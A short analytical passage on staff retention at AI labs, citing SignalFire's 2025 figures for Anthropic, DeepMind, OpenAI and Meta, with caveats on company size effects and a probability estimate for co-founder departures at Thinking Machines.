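SignalFire's 2026 report gives no retention rates for individual AI labs, but its 2025 report did. According to TechRepublic, it took people whom each company hired between 2021 and early 2023 and counted how many were still there two years later:

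| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Meta's figure may not be representative of its AI researchers. SignalFire left Meta's AI group out of its 2026 analysis of the labs because LinkedIn doesn't list it separately from the rest of the company, and the 2025 figure may also mix the two. Meta also laid off thousands of people in 2022 and 2023.

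The 2025 report also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. A difference in company size can produce part of such a gap. If a company with 1,000 engineers and one with 200 each lose 2 percent of their engineers to the other, 20 people move one way and 4 the other, a ratio of five to one even though the rates are equal.

The figures suggest that researchers are generally moving towards Anthropic, and that turnover is higher at OpenAI than at Anthropic or DeepMind. They do not show that researchers everywhere are leaving at extraordinary rates, and they do not include people's reasons for leaving.

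These figures don't include a separate rate for Thinking Machines, which lost four of its six co-founders in 17 months. If each co-founder had been as likely to leave as the OpenAI employees in SignalFire's data, the chance of losing at least four would have been about 4 percent. That suggests unusually high turnover, but the calculation assumes that the co-founders left independently, and Zoph and Metz left together. Thinking Machines also attracted attention partly because its founders left, and among 25 or 30 similar start-ups, at least one would be likely to lose that many by chance.
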